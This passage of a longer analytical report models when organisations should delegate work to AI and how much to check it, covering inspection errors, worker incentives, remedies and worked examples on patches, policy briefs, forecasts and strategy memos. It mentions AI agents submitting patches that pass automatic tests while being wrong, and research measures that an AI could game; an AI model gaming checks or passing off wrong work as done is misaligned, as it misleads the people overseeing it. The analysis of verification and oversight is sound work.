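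The auditors' own mistakes distort what a sample shows. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a dissertation on quality control, criticises the traditional assumption that inspectors make none. If r and f are the auditors' own recall and false alarm rate, the error rate they observe is

er + (1 − e)f

With an r of 0.7 and an f of 0.05, an AI that is wrong on 30% of tasks appears to be wrong on 24.5%, and one that is wrong on 1% appears to be wrong on 5.7%. A team that knows r and f can correct for this by subtracting f from the observed rate and dividing by r − f. When errors are rare, though, nearly all the flags are false, and a small mistake in f can make the corrected rate far too high or too low.

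### When the checker does not bear the loss

So far we have assumed that the person who decides how long to check also bears the whole loss from a missed error, but an employee usually doesn't. Suppose L is 1,010 hours, as in the illustration without a ceiling, but the employee suffers only a tenth of it, perhaps as embarrassment or a worse performance review. The best length of check for the employee is then 2.9 hours instead of 5.3. The chance of a missed error rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, and the expected cost to everyone rises from 8.3 hours to 15.9, which is more than the ten hours it takes to do the task by hand. An employee who bears less than about 1.5% of the loss won't check at all.

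*Delegation and Verification under AI*, by Huang and colleagues, analyses this conflict in detail. A worker chooses whether to delegate a task and how much effort, from 0 to 1, to put into checking the result. An institution cares about the same outcome but has more at stake. The chance of detecting an AI error rises with effort, at a diminishing rate. A common form is 1 − exp(−αs), where α is the worker's skill at checking, so α plays the role of k. For their main example, they use the similar curve

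1 − 1/(1 + 2αs)

In the model, the worker also has an efficiency, β, and doing the task by hand costs 5(1 − β). The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort.

The table shows the results of each choice for a worker with an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.5, for whom the task costs 2.5 units by hand. These are the default values.

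| Choice | Success rate | Value to worker | Value to institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75.0% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Delegate, no check | 65.0% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegate, effort 0.49 | 71.0% | **3.25** | 6.25 |
| Delegate, effort 1 | 74.8% | 3.15 | **7.06** |

The worker does best by delegating the work and checking it with about half of full effort. This leaves the institution with less than it had before AI, even though the worker knows the AI's true error rate and has made no mistake. A full check would give the institution 0.81 more and the worker only 0.10 less.

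Small differences between workers can also lead to very different choices. For a worker with an α of 0.1, delegating without a check saves the cost of doing the task but lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, which is worth 1.4 units to the worker. If the task costs 1.35 units by hand (a β of 0.73), the worker does it by hand. If it costs 1.45 (a β of 0.71), the worker delegates and checks nothing, and the value to the institution drops from about 7.1 to 4.9. So an institution that saw careful work from one employee could get unchecked AI output from another who is only slightly slower.

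For the same reason, improving the AI or the checking can leave the institution worse off. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the worker who used to do the task by hand now delegates it unchecked. The task's success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and the value to the institution falls to 6.2. If better checking raises a worker's α from 0.34 to 0.36, with a β of 0.8, the worker switches from working by hand to checked delegation, and the institution loses about 0.15.

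The switches are sudden in the basic model because splitting tasks between options never beats using the best single option. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster than the share of work delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change is gradual. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty also makes the switches more gradual. In both versions, some workers still delegate when doing so harms the institution.

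The same conflict can arise between a company and the rest of society. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to check too little, partly because each pays for its own checks while others benefit from the tools and safety knowledge those checks produce. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that choose both how much AI to use and how closely to verify it, and finds that their owners do not necessarily buy too little verification. If firms share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification could make society better off. Even then, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification helps. Whether firms check too little may therefore depend on what they would otherwise do with the money.

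### Remedies

Huang and colleagues compare several ways to get better results from workers. The table applies versions of them to the worker with an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.5, using the same default values. The last row is an additional calculation.

| Change | Checking effort | Success rate | Value to institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 71.0% | 6.25 |
| Pay the worker 1 unit per success | 0.59 | 71.9% | 5.72 |
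| Pay 0.2 per unit of checking effort | 0.75 | 73.1% | 6.56 |
| Train the worker, raising α to 0.4 | 0.62 | 73.7% | 6.89 |
| Raise the AI's success rate to 70% | 0.33 | 73.8% | 7.04 |
| Pay 0.1 for a full check only | 1 | 74.8% | 6.96 |

Paying for success makes the institution worse off because it also pays the bonus on the many successes that would have happened anyway. Paying for checking works better, but the institution still gets only 6.56, compared with 6.75 if the worker did the task by hand. The small bonus for a full check works well because the worker was nearly indifferent. Training is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.64 per task. Unlike in the case of the worker with an α of 0.1, the better AI helps here, even though the worker now checks less.

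Whoever pays for a check needs a way to see that it was done. A record that a reviewer had a document open for an hour doesn't show that they looked for errors. Written work from the reviewer is better evidence, such as the statutory passage that supports each entry in the table. Planting known errors in the document and seeing whether the reviewer finds them can also show whether they checked it.

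An organisation could instead penalise people for missed errors that turn up later, but this works poorly when the stakes are high. Suppose it audits one accepted output in twenty and the auditors catch 80% of the errors in those outputs. The auditors would find only 4% of all missed errors, so each penalty would have to be 25 times L to make the employee bear the full expected loss. If L is 1,010 hours, each penalty would be more than twelve years of work.

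Legal liability has a similar limit, since a company can't pay for a loss much larger than its assets. Catalini and colleagues expect stronger liability to favour companies that sell a guaranteed result instead of access to an AI agent. Such a company would need enough capital to cover failures, and would have a reason to check the agent's work because it bears the loss. This could work for errors that an insurer can price, but much less well for a catastrophe.

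Deadlines can undo all of these remedies. When Huang and colleagues limit workers' time, some who would have done the task by hand no longer can, and those who are poor at checking delegate without checking. A manager who wants careful reviews has to schedule time for them.

The model supports the direction of these effects much better than their size. Very general assumptions imply that people who bear less of a loss put less effort into preventing it. The numbers come from values that Huang and colleagues chose to make the switches visible, and the paper does not estimate how large the effects are in any real workplace. The model also covers only one worker and one task, and it leaves out professional pride and the chance that people who always delegate become worse at doing and checking the work. An organisation could use the model to choose which remedies to try, then measure recall before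 and after.

An AI reviewer has no career or salary to protect, so the organisation can write the stakes into its prompt. Lijo's reviewer closely followed the figures it was given. This removes the conflict between worker and institution, but whoever writes the prompt decides how much the reviewer checks. If that person sets the harm or the error rate too low, the reviewer may check nothing.

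## The rule applied to security, governance, forecasting and strategy work

An AI safety organisation might ask AI to patch a known flaw in its software, write a policy brief, estimate a probability for a decision, or advise whether to commit the whole organisation to one plan. V/P is lowest for the strategic advice, because a few people can read and discuss a memo in an afternoon. But under the full rule, the advice is the worst of the four tasks to delegate.

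All quantities below are in hours of expert work. Some inputs come from published measurements, and the rest are illustrative values, each with a range. Generation cost and false alarms are set to zero. Harm, L, is again the average of the reversible and irreversible losses, weighted by q and 1 − q.

### Security: a patch for a known flaw

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI agents on 213 tasks in which the agent gets a program's code and an input that crashes it, and has to repair the flaw. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks but produced a fully correct patch in only 59.2%, so its error rate e was about 0.41. The average run cost less than $3. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 a task increased the success rate by only about two percentage points.

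Automatic tests make V almost zero, but their recall can be very low. The best agent got 40.8% of its patches wrong. Rerunning the original crash caught about 7% of these wrong patches, and a wider set of crashing inputs caught 45%. Many of the remaining patches stopped the crash but changed what the program did. For example, the agent Buttercup fixed a crash in a network analysis program by deleting the code that extracted metadata from encrypted traffic.

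Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so e may be lower on ordinary flaws, but other results are not much better. *SoK* (2026) reviews the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for systems that find and repair flaws. Among patches that had passed every automatic check, experts judged 38% of one AI tool's and 46% of another's to be wrong. For two of the more accurate competition entries, the figure was 16–21%. The winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025), reports that its system submitted patches for 42 flaws and the organisers gave credit for 31. The error rate was much higher in Al-Maamari's *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), which found that three-quarters of 319 AI patches for Java programs were not fully correct.

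The competition review also gives an estimate of V. Experts spent one person-week checking 53 patches from one tool and another checking 57 from the other, or about 45 minutes a patch. Checking a single patch on its own may take longer, because the experts often saw several patches for the same flaw. If we assume for illustration that writing a patch by hand takes eight hours, V/P is about 0.09.

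Nobody has measured the recall of these experts, because their verdicts served as the correct answers. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but labour-intensive, so a recall of 0.8 seems a reasonable guess. Less experienced or hurried reviewers may do worse. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) gave 111 students and 14 professionals up to 75 minutes to compare two patches for each of four flaws. After each choice, participants were told that a person had written one of the patches, although AI had written both. Most ignored the label, but those who switched tended to choose the patch labelled as human-written, which suggests that some verdicts depended on more than the code.

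People make mistakes in patches too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated patching, cites a study in which about 12% of security patches were defective: 7% did not fully fix the flaw and 5% introduced a new one. This is the only measured human error rate (h) for any of the four tasks, so the calculations below set h to 0.12 for all four and then vary it.

A team can roll back a bad patch quickly, but it can't recall secrets that an attacker stole in the meantime. If 95% of errors are reversible (q = 0.95), and a reversible error costs 40 hours and an irreversible one 5,000, the average cost of an error, L, is 288 hours. With e rounded to 0.4, the expected cost is 43 hours for a patch written by hand and 37 hours for an AI patch with expert review. For an AI patch checked only by the wider automatic tests, the expected cost is 71 hours, even though V/P is close to zero.

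### Governance: a policy brief

Some claims in a policy brief are much harder to check than others. Confirming that a cited report exists takes a minute or two, but checking whether a licensing rule caused companies to report more incidents may take days, and experts may still disagree.

A review for the Australian government shows how much trouble even the easy claims can cause. In December 2024, the employment department commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the government's system for enforcing welfare recipients' obligations. The government paid A$440,000, according to Newsday (2025). The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited nonexistent research papers and, as Paoli (2025) describes, included a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

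Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show how the correction happened. On 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the report, a journalist asked the department about errors that a welfare academic had noticed. The report cited two books that their supposed author had never written. It also cited a real article, under the wrong title, to support design principles. According to the journalist, that article argued against the kind of system involved. Checking only whether each source existed would have caught the invented books but could have missed the misused article.

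Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case. Its chief risk officer oversaw an independent review of the whole report, and the firm delivered a corrected version on 26 September, five weeks after the journalist's enquiry. Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. The department demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587, or 22% of the fee, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. In its apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

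At an illustrative A$200 an hour, the instalment would pay for about 490 hours of work. That leaves out the damage to both organisations' reputations and the time they spent on the correction. Checking every citation would probably have taken a few days.

In a similar case, South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy on 26 April 2026 because at least 10% of its academic references were fictitious, according to DLA Piper (2026). African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026) reports that Cabinet had approved the draft on 25 March and 1 April, and that the government had published it on 10 April for two months of public comment. Mail & Guardian's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fake citations* (2026) quotes the minister responsible as saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue".

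The policy was still a draft, so the government could withdraw it before it took effect. In both cases, people outside the organisation exposed the errors. A confidential brief to a minister would have no such readers, so its errors could stay hidden much longer.

Suppose a brief takes 60 hours to write and 12 to check, so V/P is 0.2. No source measures e for policy briefs, so this example uses 0.3, somewhat above the 0.18 estimated earlier from GDPval's severity ratings. It sets r at 0.5, between the journal reviewers' recall and that of the best AI checkers. Suppose also that 90% of missed errors are correctable (q = 0.9), and that a correctable error costs 500 hours, about what Deloitte was asked to repay, while a permanent one costs 3,000. The average cost of a missed error, L, is then 750 hours. Checked delegation has an expected cost of 147 hours and writing by hand 150, so the choice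 is nearly even.

### Forecasting: a probability behind a decision

Suppose an organisation will start building a new safety test now if there is at least a 30% chance that AI models will gain a certain dangerous ability within a year. If the evidence supports 45%, an estimate of 35% does no harm because the organisation still starts now, but an estimate of 20% is an error that matters because it would lead the organisation not to. For a forecast, e is therefore the probability that the estimate falls on the wrong side of the decision threshold.

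A one-year forecast can be tested only when the year is over, and even then one outcome reveals little, because an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five. A reviewer can check the data and arithmetic beforehand, but must use judgement to decide whether the probability is too low, and that judgement may have the same bias as the forecaster's.

Forecasts of AI progress are good evidence of such a bias. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Among the groups Todd considered, only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and their overestimates were slight.

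Todd made the same mistake in August 2025, when he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast was higher than most, so a typical panel member reviewing it would probably have suggested lowering it.

Other forecasts missed by more. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

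However, Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against a result of 40.7%. The survey was less accurate on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, with a forecast of 62% against a result of 82%. Comparing Todd's 32% with the survey's 40%, which was a forecast for a year earlier, would have exposed the disagreement. A reviewer who consults a different group of forecasters may therefore have higher recall than one who only rereads the reasoning.

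Interim results can also reveal an error before the final date. By the end of 2025, FrontierMath scores had passed Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, so anyone relying on that forecast could have corrected it a year early. Checking interim results reduces the time an error goes undetected only when the quantity changes gradually enough to track, so it helps less with sudden events.

Suppose a forecast takes 20 hours to make and three to review, e is 0.3, and r is only 0.2 because of shared bias. The organisation has a 0.7 probability of recovering from a wrong forecast, which would take 50 hours, and otherwise loses 400 hours, so L is 155 hours. Counting expected losses, checked delegation then takes 43 hours, compared with 39 for a forecast made by hand.

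Shared bias also raises h, because the people who would otherwise make the forecast would probably make the same mistake. With the other figures unchanged, delegation becomes the better choice if people are wrong more than about 15% of the time. Todd's results suggest that people could well be wrong that often on questions about AI progress, although a forecast can miss a benchmark score and still fall on the right side of a decision threshold.

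### Strategy: advice to commit to one course

Suppose an AI writes a memo recommending that a safety organisation move all its staff into one research programme for two years. A person would need 80 hours to do the analysis and write the memo. The organisation's leaders spend a total of four hours reading and discussing it, so V/P is 0.05.

No study seems to have measured e or r for advice of this kind, and measuring them would be hard. The organisation sees what happens after its choice but not what would have happened after the others. Luck also affects whether a plan succeeds, so the outcome doesn't reliably show whether the plan was good. Reviewers can check the memo's facts and look for contradictions, but they can't compare its conclusion with a known answer. The values of 0.3 for e (range 0.1 to 0.5) and 0.2 for r (range 0 to 0.5) are guesses.

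The commitment would also be hard to reverse. Staff whose skills are no longer wanted leave, funders make other plans, and partners find others to work with. Suppose q is 0.3, a reversal takes 1,000 hours, and a permanent mistake wastes 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. L is then 7,300 hours. Checked delegation would use up 1,813 hours on average, compared with 956 for working by hand.

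People also make strategic mistakes, and nobody knows how often. With these figures, delegation becomes the better choice if people give bad advice more than about 24% of the time. Someone who thinks human strategists are wrong that often has a good reason to delegate, but should also question whether anyone should make such a large commitment based on one memo.

### The four tasks compared

The table compares the tasks, with ranges in brackets. The ranges for L come from varying q alone. L* is the break-even harm when people make errors in 12% of tasks. The last row is the expected cost of checked delegation divided by the cost of working by hand, so delegation is worthwhile if this ratio is below 1.

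| | Patch | Policy brief | Forecast | Strategic advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (hours) | 8 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| V (hours) | 0.75 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| V/P | 0.09 (0.02–0.4) | 0.20 (0.1–0.4) | 0.15 (0.08–0.3) | 0.05 (0.03–0.1) |
| e | 0.4 (0.16–0.75) | 0.3 (0.1–0.5) | 0.3 (0.1–0.5) | 0.3 (0.1–0.5) |
| r | 0.8 (0.5–0.95) | 0.5 (0.3–0.75) | 0.2 (0–0.5) | 0.2 (0–0.5) |
| q | 0.95 (0.8–0.99) | 0.9 (0.7–0.99) | 0.7 (0.4–0.9) | 0.3 (0.1–0.7) |
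| L (hours) | 288 (90–1,032) | 750 (525–1,250) | 155 (85–260) | 7,300 (3,700–9,100) |
| L* (hours) | No limit | 813 | 124 | 560 |
| Relative cost | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.90 |

The order by V/P is strategic advice, patch, forecast, policy brief. Under the full rule, the order is patch, policy brief, forecast, strategic advice. The advice drops from first to last, the brief rises from last to second, and only the forecast keeps its place.

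The patch has no break-even harm because 11.8% of the AI patches that pass review are wrong, slightly less than the 12% for people. That margin is far too small to rely on, especially because the two rates come from different sets of flaws. In all four cases, using the AI's output unchecked would have a higher expected cost than checking it.

### Which input decides the order

We can find out which input matters most by giving all four tasks the same value for one input at a time and recalculating the relative costs.

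| Change | Patch | Policy brief | Forecast | Strategic advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| V/P is 0.1 for all | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.90 |
| e is 0.3 for all | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.90 |
| r is 0.5 for all | 1.57 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| q is 0.9 for all | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| L is 20 times P for all | 0.82 | 1.09 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| h is 0.05 for all | 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 4.01 |
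| h is 0.25 for all | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

The order depends most on recall. If all four tasks have the same recall, the order becomes forecast, brief, advice, patch, whether that recall is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The patch comes first in the original ranking only because experts can probably recognise a bad patch much more often than a bad forecast. Giving every task the same reversibility moves the forecast to first place. The order stays the same if every task has the same V/P, or if the checking time for every task is doubled or halved.

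Raising the human error rate, h, from 0.05 to 0.25 doesn't change the order in which the organisation should delegate the tasks, but at 0.05 it should delegate none of them and at 0.25 it should delegate all of them. A rough value of h is therefore enough to decide which task to delegate first, but deciding whether to delegate at all requires a much better one.

The error rate alone can still change where a task ranks. If e for strategic advice were 0.1 instead of 0.3, its relative cost would fall from 1.90 to 0.64, the lowest of the four. The ranking depends on numbers that nobody has measured, particularly e and r for forecasts and strategy. A team could start measuring them by testing reviewers on forecasting questions that have resolved but whose answers the reviewers don't know, or by removing a serious option from a sound strategy memo to see whether anyone notices.

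### What published advice considers

People who want AI to do more safety work have published several kinds of advice on what to hand over first. Most of it focuses more on speed and measurable progress than on the harm a missed error could cause.

One approach compares research directions by how well they suit AI labour. Work ranks higher if many agents can do it in parallel, it divides into short tasks, and it contributes quickly to aligning very capable systems. Short tasks should lower e, and a larger contribution means a higher B, the value of a sound result. The approach also includes a warning about fields where research can look successful without achieving much. For example, an interpretability method might explain half of a model's behaviour when the dangerous part is in the last one per cent. In the rule, this corresponds to low recall. The approach provides little information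 about V, L or q.

Others argue that organisations should start automating now. They distinguish automating a process that people have already designed, such as generating test questions for a model, from automating the research itself, including the choice of what to study. They think current AI can do the first in areas such as evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and monitoring, but are more doubtful about the second. They are mainly concerned with e, which depends on what current models can do, and r, because they want measures of success that an AI can't easily game. They consider harm mostly as part of the general aim of avoiding large risks.

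A third group wants to speed up AI tools that would help people avoid catastrophes, such as better forecasting systems and tools for negotiating and verifying agreements. It concentrates on B and the losses from delay. It recommends automating frequent, self-contained tasks with clear inputs and outputs, which usually have a low V. It considers reversibility in one important case, warning that tools for making binding commitments could lock in decisions before people understand them well enough.

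They make a strong case that delay is harmful. AI abilities are advancing quickly, so a defence that is a few months late may miss the danger it was meant to prevent. Research that makes AI more capable also tends to have clearer measures of success than safety research, which makes it easier to automate. Safety teams may therefore fall further behind if they wait until AI can do everything reliably. Building the necessary software and learning to supervise AI also take time, so an organisation that starts late may be unable to use better models when they appear.

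The rule can include this if the cost of delay, D, is added whenever a person has to do the work by hand. Delegation is then better when

D(1 − er) > C − (P + hL)

where C is the expected cost of checked delegation without any delay. For the forecast, a delay that costs more than about four hours is enough to justify delegating. Many delays would cost that much, so the advocates' argument probably settles this case.

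For the strategic advice, delegation would be worthwhile only if the delay it avoided did as much harm as losing about 910 hours of work. An 80-hour memo takes one person two weeks, and a ten-person organisation works 800 hours in that time, so delegation would not be worthwhile even if everyone stopped work until the memo was ready. Only something outside the organisation could make the delay that harmful, such as a government deciding on a major AI law that week.

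Another good reason to delegate some work early is that each task a team delegates and then audits gives it information about e and r. The team risks least by getting that information from tasks with low L, which supports the advice to start with self-contained, well-measured work.

### Splitting a task by stakes

An organisation can delegate part of a task. With the policy brief, for example, it can separate gathering facts and sources from making causal claims and recommendations. The figures below for the two parts are invented, but together they roughly match those for the whole brief in the main table.

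| | Facts and sources | Causal claims and recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| P (hours) | 25 | 35 |
| V (hours) | 3 | 9 |
| e | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| r | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| h | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| L (hours) | 500 | 650 |
| Expected cost by hand | 50 | 100 |
| Expected cost, delegated and checked | 17 | 117 |

Delegating only the facts and sources has a total expected cost of 117 hours, compared with 150 for writing everything by hand and 147 for delegating the whole brief. Most of the gain comes from using AI where a checker can open each source and compare it with the text.

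Deloitte used AI for this kind of work, and delegating the citations was reasonable. But with the table's figures, using the facts and sources unchecked has an expected cost of 75 hours, which is more than four times the cost with a check and more than the cost of doing the work by hand. To reach a recall of 0.9, the checker has to read the relevant passage in each source, because looking up the title won't reveal that an article argues the opposite of the claim it is cited for.

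For strategic advice, splitting the commitment into stages may be more useful than splitting the memo. Suppose the organisation first moves one team into the new programme for three months. If q rises to 0.8, a reversal takes 200 hours and a permanent mistake does harm equivalent to 1,000 hours, then L falls from 7,300 hours to 360. That is below the break-even harm of 560, so the organisation could delegate the advice for the trial. Deciding whether to move everyone else would be a separate task with a much higher L, and people could make that decision using the trial's results.

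The same approach works for the other two tasks. Before delegating a patch, a team could move its secrets to a machine the flawed program can't reach. If that reduced the irreversible loss from 5,000 hours to 500, L would fall from 288 hours to 63. For a forecast, the AI could collect past results and extend the trends while a person sets the final probability. The person could also ask the AI for forecasts that resolve within a month or two, which would show whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low.

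If the work is split, someone has to define the parts and put them together, and an error in one part can spoil the next. If a person bases the brief's recommendations on a wrong fact from the AI, the harm may be much greater than the effort of correcting a footnote, so L for the facts has to include that harm. The person who writes the recommendations may also understand the sources less well than someone who gathered them.

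Small reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible one. If the organisation extends its three-month trial four times without a proper review, it may have hired specialists and closed its other programmes before anyone decides to commit. The organisation could require a new decision at each extension that counts the harm from the whole commitment so far rather than from the next three months alone.
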